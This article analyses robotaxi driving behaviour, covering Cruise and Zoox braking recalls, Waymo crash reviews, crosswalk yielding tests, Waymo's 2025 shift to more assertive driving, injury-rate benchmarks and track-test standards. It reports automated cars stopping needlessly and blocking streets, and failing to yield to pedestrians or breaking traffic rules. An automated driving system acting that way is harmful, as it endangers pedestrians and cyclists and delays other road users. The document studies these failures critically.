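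If half of all misses injure someone, one miss causes as many injuries as about 950 hard stops, close to the ratio of 1,000 assumed earlier for the braking threshold. If only one miss in ten injures someone, the ratio falls to about 190, and the car should brake hard only when the risk is above roughly 0.5%. These estimates are crude because they treat all injuries as equally severe and include justified stops.

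Cruise told NHTSA that its cars were much less likely than human drivers to brake unexpectedly, and it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It filed the recall anyway to end the investigation. By then it had changed its perception, prediction and planning software.

The Zoox investigation began after two crashes four days apart in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, according to Zoox, the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it just as a motorcyclist behind it sped up, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly and moved across behind the vehicle, and the software wrongly expected a collision and braked. Both motorcyclists hit the back of the vehicle, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that both were injured.

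In the Las Vegas crash, caution towards one vulnerable road user led to a collision with another. A planner could reduce this danger by braking more gently when someone is close behind. But Cruise's recall shows that tracking road users behind the car can also cause false alarms, because the software may mispredict their paths.

Zoox acknowledged in its recall notice that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The company had argued that neither fault was a safety defect because the situations were rare and the crashes were not severe. It also said that neither fault had recurred after the April crashes.

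### Waymo cars hit while yielding

Waymo drives far more than Cruise or Zoox ever did, so its crash reports give a fuller picture. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Rear-end, Waymo car stopped at a stop sign or light | 24 |
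| Rear-end, Waymo car moving | 13 |
| Rear-end, Waymo car yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Rear-end, other | 5 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo car from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo car | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo car | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in this period, so a serious rear-end crash while yielding happened at most about once every 17 million miles. In one of the six crashes, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car, and died.

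These six crashes aren't necessarily false alarms, because a car is right to stop for someone who then crosses, even if the driver behind fails to stop. The cases where the Waymo car may have been at fault are better evidence of overcaution. Understanding AI concludes that nearly all of these mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. For example, one car stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another vehicle hit it from behind.

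Yielding can also put the car in a rider's way. In Palo Alto, a Waymo car turning right stopped inside the crosswalk for an approaching cyclist, who had a red light and rode into the car's side. A Zoox vehicle stopped in a crosswalk for an oncoming car turning left, and a scooter rider who also had a red light swerved and hit the Zoox's rear corner. Both accounts come from the companies' own reports, so another witness might have described the crashes differently.

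A crash in Denver on 27 August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a needless stop from a proper one. An empty Waymo car stopped at an intersection, and the car behind it stopped too. A third driver then hit the second car and pushed it into the Waymo, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Nobody was seriously hurt.

Both human drivers said the Waymo car had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one had seen nobody crossing. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who then crossed safely. The intersection has no marked crosswalk, but state law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians there. Police cited the driver of the third vehicle for following too closely.

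The second driver managed to stop, so the Waymo car probably didn't brake too hard for a driver following at a sensible distance to stop in time. That doesn't prove there was a pedestrian, but video from the car could show whether there was one. If Waymo is right, its software correctly predicted that a person standing at the kerb would cross, and the drivers behind mistook the stop for a malfunction because they hadn't noticed the person.

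### Blocked streets and slow rides

Cars that stop when they are unsure what to do can also block the street. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), Cruise said its cars sometimes paused for long periods because they were designed to err on the side of caution. NHTSA found that none of the Cruise stoppages it reviewed had caused a crash or injury, but noted that the danger depends heavily on where the car stops.

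San Francisco's transport agency counted 877 unusual incidents involving robotaxis in 2023, according to The Frisc, a local news site. The monthly count peaked at 200 in August and fell to 10 in November, after Cruise lost its permit. Many of the reports came from social media, city employees and residents, so the totals also depend on how much attention people were paying. The counts cover many kinds of odd behaviour and don't measure how much time other road users lost. The fire department's separate records include a Waymo car that blocked a narrow street and held up a vehicle for four minutes on its way to a medical emergency.

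A needless stop causes more total delay on a busier street. Suppose a robotaxi stops for 10 seconds, and the cars queuing behind it then set off at two-second intervals. If a car arrives every six seconds, the robotaxi loses 10 seconds, the next car 6 and the one after that 2, for a total of 18 seconds. If traffic doubles, so that a car arrives every three seconds, ten vehicles lose a total of 55 seconds, about three times as much.

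Passengers notice the caution as well. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, interviewed a regular customer in San Francisco who used to avoid taking Waymo cars downtown. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. In *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (Axios, August 2026), the reporter found the ride smooth and "cautious, but not to a fault". These are only two people's impressions. The number of harsh braking events per mile would be a better measure of comfort, especially if needless stops were counted separately from necessary ones.

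### Failing to yield

NHTSA's second Cruise investigation began with two reports of injured pedestrians and two videos that members of the public had posted. The agency didn't yet know how many similar incidents there had been, according to its *PE23018 Open Resume* (2023). In one video, a Cruise car steers towards someone walking a dog before braking, and the person pulls back on the leash. In the other, a car narrowly avoids four pedestrians in a crosswalk, including two small children, and drives on.

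According to Insurance Journal (2023), Cruise replied that its cars had been tracking all the pedestrians in both videos and that it had since made changes to give people more space. If that is right, perception worked, and the problem was in either the prediction or how much room the planner allowed.

In each of the five collisions that NHTSA counted, the Cruise car tried to avoid the pedestrian but could not. The agency closed its investigation after Cruise had shut down, without deciding whether the cars had been cautious enough. The recall it cited concerned what a car does after a collision, because a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet.

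Waymo faced a similar complaint in December 2024, when the *Washington Post* published Geoffrey Fowler's crosswalk test. Within a week, he had filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop after he stepped into the crosswalk. Some passed him while he stood on a small median halfway across the road.

According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars next to it don't yield. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. Planetizen quotes him calling it "classic Silicon Valley hubris" to put the software's prediction above a law meant to protect him.

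Waymo's point about adjacent cars has some merit, because a car that yields can lead a pedestrian into the path of one that doesn't. But a car that follows this policy will be least likely to yield where human drivers ignore pedestrians, which is where pedestrians most need cars to stop.

Whether a car can stop gently for a pedestrian also depends on its speed. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the limit was 35 mph and that many human drivers also drove through. At that speed, with the half-second delay assumed earlier, a car 40 metres away would have to brake at 3.8 m/s², about twice the rate that passengers barely notice. A car 70 metres away could stop gently. Knowing how far away each car was when Fowler stepped out would therefore show which ones could easily have stopped.

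Best of AI's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025) reports second-hand that about 30% of the Waymo cars stopped. If this refers to the same week of filming, Fowler encountered roughly 19 cars, a sample small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Even so, cars that reliably obeyed the crosswalk law would not have failed to stop a dozen times in a week, unless most of the cars were too close to stop. The test is good evidence that Waymo's cars often failed to yield at this crosswalk, but not that they did worse than human drivers.

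A more recent incident involved a two-year-old girl who fell in a San Francisco crosswalk in late August 2026. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, Maxwell (2026) reports that her father saw a Waymo car leave a nearby stop sign just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to shield her, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says its sensors had detected them both and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

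The two accounts differ on whether the car stopped for the child or for her father. A gap of 4 metres would be enough to stop from about 10 mph under the earlier braking assumptions, so the car doesn't seem to have been near the limit of its brakes. Its speed record and video could show when it began to slow and whether it set off while the girl was still in the crosswalk, which would have been undercautious even if it was always going to stop in time. The father noticed the car's signal that it was yielding, but he reasonably didn't wait to find out whether it would.

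In June 2026, SFist summarised a CNN investigation that reviewed records and videos of hundreds of Waymo incidents, including alleged failures to yield and close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards, cyclists and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

In 2025 Waymo made its cars less passive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The queue calculation supports this argument, since the same hesitation delays more people on a crowded street.

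The change was visible by June 2025, when SFist described a ride that the *San Francisco Chronicle* took with Riggs. He had noticed "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" in the cars. For example, they had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side, as many human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules.

If a pedestrian has just left the car's lane and has one more 3.5-metre lane to cross, rolling forward immediately saves about 2.5 seconds. The main danger is that the pedestrian turns back, or that a child is following a few steps behind an adult. A car that accelerates gently from rest, at 1.5 m/s², reaches only about 3 mph after one second and can stop within a metre, so a collision is unlikely if the software reacts promptly. But the pedestrian can't know that it will. One man told Bindley that a Waymo car caught him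 off guard when it began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front.

David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, argues that assertive cars are safer because they do what other people on the road expect. SFist says it had not seen the data behind this claim. The argument is plausible for rear-end crashes, since a following driver is less likely to hit a car that stops only when a human would. It is weaker for pedestrians at crosswalks, because human drivers often fail to yield there, and a car that drives like them may be predictable but still unsafe to walk in front of.

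Other observed changes had little to do with pedestrians. Waymo cars learned to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, which Ludwick defended as a sensible choice between conflicting rules. People also reported lane changes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific violations. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said Waymo denied making its cars bend the rules on purpose.

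Waymo has publicly described regular updates and tests of different behaviours, but it hasn't made clear how it changed the software. It might have raised the level of risk at which a car brakes, or trained its networks on bolder examples of human driving. Or it might have improved its predictions, so that the cars could hesitate less without taking more risk. Better predictions would benefit pedestrians, but a higher braking threshold would make the cars fail to yield more often. Riggs's impression of greater "anticipation" is consistent with improved predictions, but a passenger would find it hard to tell which change Waymo had made.

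Changing the driving style also makes earlier safety records less informative. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Koopman's proposal that companies "reset the odometer" for incident data after a major update. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, responds that the company rigorously tests every major update on real roads and in simulation.

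The available evidence doesn't show that Waymo's cars simply went from overcautious to reckless. Fowler filmed his test before the 2025 changes became noticeable, when the cars had a reputation for being too polite. Understanding AI reviewed crashes from after the changes and still found that most of the cars' mistakes came from too much caution. However, serious crashes are a poor measure of failures to yield, because they don't include cases where a pedestrian avoids being hit by jumping back onto the kerb.

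### Why incidents don't show which mistake is more common

People are more likely to report some mistakes than others. Suppose that in one month a fleet makes 10,000 needless stops and fails to yield to 500 pedestrians. If witnesses report one in 1,000 of the needless stops and one in 25 of the failures to yield, the city receives 10 complaints about overcaution and 20 about undercaution. Judged by complaints alone, the fleet looks more reckless than overcautious, although it makes 20 needless stops for every failure to yield.

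Crash reports can bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because they include needless stops that cause rear-end crashes but usually omit cases where a car drives past someone in a crosswalk. Julia Friedlander, who oversees self-driving car policy at San Francisco's transport agency, told The Frisc in 2024 that neither the city nor state or federal regulators received enough data to judge the cars' performance clearly. Arizona lawmakers later proposed that companies report near misses, but their bill failed to advance, according to SFist.

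Even accurate counts would not settle whether the cars should be bolder or more careful, because a failure to yield can do far more harm than a needless stop. Some encounters are also hard to classify. In Denver, the human drivers called the Waymo car's stop needless, while the company said the car was yielding.

A fleet can easily be both overcautious and undercautious if its software overestimates some people's chance of crossing and underestimates others'. Suppose that a car brakes whenever the predicted chance is above 0.1%. Its software predicts a 0.3% chance that someone chatting at the kerb will cross, when the real chance is 0.01%. It predicts a 0.05% chance for someone who has stepped into the crosswalk and paused, when the real chance is 5%. The car stops for the person at the kerb and drives past the one in the crosswalk. Raising the threshold to 0.5% removes the needless stop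 but not the failure to yield. Lowering it to 0.04% makes the car yield but keeps the needless stop. Correcting both mistakes requires better predictions, or a rule that the car must yield to anyone standing in a crosswalk.

The two mistakes can also come from separate parts of the software. Two months after its recall for braking too hard, Zoox filed another. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a stopped vehicle might lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving again. Changing how readily the car brakes would not have fixed this, because the planner can't respond to a person who is no longer on its list of tracked objects.

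Comparing yielding rates at the same crosswalk would be much more informative than collecting incidents. Avignone and colleagues did this for driverless shuttles in Italy, but a slow shuttle is a poor guide to how a robotaxi behaves on a 35 mph road in San Francisco.

To make the comparison fair, a trained pedestrian could step out the same way each time, when the approaching car is at a set distance that leaves it room to stop. Detecting a difference between yielding rates of 80% and 90% would take about 200 encounters with each type of car. Observers would also need to record how often the cars stopped for people at the kerb who did not want to cross, because a car that stopped for everyone would have a perfect yielding rate.

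## What crash rates and official tests show

Showing whether driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do requires a count of injuries over a known number of miles, which complaints and single incidents don't provide. Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate an injury rate.

### Waymo's injury figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the table come from Waymo's safety page and include every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. The expected numbers are for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

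| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Waymo marks both reductions as statistically significant but gives no intervals, so the intervals here are calculated from its counts. They account for chance variation in Waymo's small counts but not for errors in the expected counts.

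The method comes from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. At 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 93% and 84%. These results aren't independent, because each total includes the earlier miles.

These figures help with one worry from the previous section, that Waymo's good record might date from before it made its cars more assertive. Nearly four-fifths of the miles came after the period covered by the 2025 study. Even if all 7 pedestrian crashes and all 9 cyclist crashes had happened in those later miles, the reductions over those miles would still be about 90% for pedestrian crashes and 82% for cyclist crashes.

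### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The human benchmark starts with police crash reports and traffic mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. They then make two adjustments.

The first adjustment divides the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected numbers would be about 63 for pedestrians and 44 for cyclists, and the reductions would be 89% and 80%.

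The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers injure pedestrians 0.4 times per million miles downtown and 0.05 times in the suburbs. If a tenth of human driving is downtown, the average is 0.085. If a robotaxi company does 60% of its driving downtown, its rate should be compared with a human average of 0.26, about three times as high. Waymo makes this correction by dividing the map into small squares. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

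### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing driverless crashes that an ordinary person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

The researchers began with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened on private property or under manual driving, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. For each of these, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

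Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This supports Waymo's overall claim well because the researchers used a different method and a simpler benchmark.

The evidence is much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists. Of the 64 crashes, one involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, compared with about 4.2 and 2.5 expected from the human rates. These counts are compatible with a pedestrian crash rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it, and a cyclist crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it.

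Human drivers in the study hit pedestrians 0.08 times per million miles and cyclists 0.05 times, while the expected rates in Waymo's benchmark work out at 0.34 and 0.24. Unreported crashes explain part of the difference, and location probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the crowded districts where its cars do most of their driving.

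The next table applies the institute's human rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes | Waymo's count | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, institute's rates | Change using institute's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 23 | 69% fewer (37% to 88% fewer) |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 14 | 34% fewer (70% fewer to 25% more) |

The institute's rates are almost certainly too low for the streets where Waymo drives, so this test is deliberately harsh. The improvement for pedestrians remains statistically significant under it, but the improvement for cyclists does not, so the evidence for cyclists depends on Waymo's adjustments being roughly right. The adjustments are reasonable, but an outside team could usefully recalculate the cyclist benchmark street by street.

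### Criticisms and replies

The average human driver is a low standard for safety. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that doing better than that doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that its figures measure the effect of replacing today's driving, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For individual conflicts, it instead uses NIEON, its model of an attentive driver. A stricter standard might not change the pedestrian result much. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes with pedestrians as average drivers, Waymo's 7 would compare with about 46, a reduction of 85%.

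Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare Waymo with human driving in general, because its cars have mostly used city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly solves this problem, since 48% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's data happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Stopping distances grow quickly with speed, so Waymo's record on slow streets is weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive on a 45 mph road.

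Another objection is that robotaxis are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect for all US operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, 44% of those with someone in the driverless car, and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. But this matters little for pedestrians and cyclists, who are equally exposed whether or not the car has passengers.

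Liu also says he hasn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with federal report numbers, so anyone can check the counts, but the mileage figures come from Waymo itself. The companies also write the crash descriptions, and their wording can mislead readers. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues had to rely on the same kind of description.

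None of these results apply to other companies. IIHS judged 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report, but neither company published the mileage needed to turn them into rates. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether the cars crash more or less often.

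### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said this rate is worse than the national average of one death per 80 million miles.

With only two events, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 500 million. The units also differ. Several vehicles can be in the same fatal crash, so a fleet's count should be compared with the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the institute's data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By that measure, Waymo's one per 64 million looks slightly better than average, but with so few events, neither comparison means much yet.

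Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. If we assume that a quarter of those 4,895 cases involved a pedestrian's death, human drivers kill a pedestrian about once every 180 million miles. At that rate, a self-driving fleet would be expected to kill 1.5 pedestrians in 271 million miles and would have a 22% chance of killing none, so even a record of no pedestrian deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

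The table gives the approximate mileage at which a fleet would have at least an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant reduction.

| True reduction in pedestrian deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 billion |
| 80% | 1.3 billion |
| 50% | 4.5 billion |

Koopman estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers would take about 2 billion miles, which is of the same order. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, Waymo would reach 1.3 billion miles in about five years and 4.5 billion in about twenty. A growing fleet would get there sooner, but the software will have changed many times by then, so the total would combine miles driven by different versions.

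### What injury rates leave out

Injury counts are an imprecise measure of how often cars fail to yield, because most failures hurt nobody. If Waymo's cars failed to yield twice as often and pedestrian injuries doubled as a result, the count would rise from 7 to 14, still 85% below the benchmark. The injury rate could also fall without any improvement in the driving if people learned to keep away from robotaxis.

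The rate of rear-end crashes is the closest measure of needless braking. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo reports on its own page that injury crashes between a leading and a following vehicle are down by 48%, the smallest improvement of any type listed. These make up about half of its injury crashes. Overcaution evidently doesn't make these crashes more common than they are with human drivers, but it may be one reason they have fallen less than other types.

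None of these figures include stops that only delay people, so a fleet that drove very slowly past every parked car would still have an excellent injury record.

### Testing both mistakes on a track

A track test can deliberately provoke misses and false alarms. The main US example is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, in new cars and light trucks, most of which have human drivers. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) set out its main speeds in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and the details of the false-activation tests come from the standard itself.

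| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrian ahead | Avoid contact in set tests by day and in the dark, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph |
| Steel plate lying in the road | At 50 mph, no automatic braking of 0.25 g or more |
| Gap between two parked cars | At 50 mph, no automatic braking of 0.25 g or more |

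In the pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses from either side, stands in the lane or moves along it. In another, a child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records a correction to this last scenario.

The two false-activation tests are a sensible check on radar and cameras, but neither includes a person, so a car that braked hard for everyone standing at the kerb could pass the whole standard. A tester could penalise that mistake by running the same approach many times with a dummy that sometimes walks into the road and sometimes stops at the kerb.

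The standard also has no test with a bicycle. When NHTSA proposed it, Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists welcomed the rule but called it "another example of not actually being included in vehicle safety testing", according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023).

Carmakers must comply with the automatic emergency braking standard by 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is final, but the agency is still taking comments. It says 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it asks for data on false-positive braking.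 An industry group's court challenge to the standard was on hold as of April 2026.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group said it was "particularly confounding" that the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too. NHTSA had already postponed an update to its five-star ratings that adds pedestrian braking. Carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

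Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer rating programme, tests how cars respond to cyclists and pedestrians. The cyclist tests include a bicycle crossing the car's path, a bicycle ahead in the same lane, a car turning across a cyclist, and a car door opening as a cyclist approaches. In the pedestrian tests, dummies cross in front of the car, walk along the road, and stand or walk behind a reversing car. For 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings and added more variation to the crash-avoidance tests, so that carmakers gain less by tuning their systems to a few fixed set-ups. The ratings are voluntary, and a low score doesn't stop a car from being sold.

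### What a dummy can't test

A track dummy follows a programmed path and speed. It may have moving legs, but it doesn't glance at the traffic, hesitate, or set off because the car has slowed. A car can pass the test by detecting the dummy and braking once it moves, without predicting anything. These tests therefore measure perception and braking, but little of the car's ability to predict what a pedestrian will do.

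The "running" child in these tests moves at about 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), an adult's walking pace. In the earlier example of a 2-metre gap beside a parked vehicle, a car could pass at 29 mph if the child moved at that pace, but at only 5 mph if the child ran at 3 m/s. A good result with the slower dummy is therefore weak evidence that a car would avoid a faster child.

A handful of runs also can't reveal rare failures. If a car passes all five runs of a scenario, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 45%. If it passes all 100 runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

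### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard for driverless cars. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark and close to the comparison Koopman wanted for the Santa Monica crash.

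The standard is harder to measure because there are no separate crash statistics for careful drivers. Regulators could instead use local comparisons of speeds past a school and yielding rates at a crosswalk, like those suggested earlier.

The Act also requires an acceptably low risk that the car will commit a traffic infraction. Driving past a pedestrian who has priority on a crossing could therefore count against a company even if nobody is hurt.
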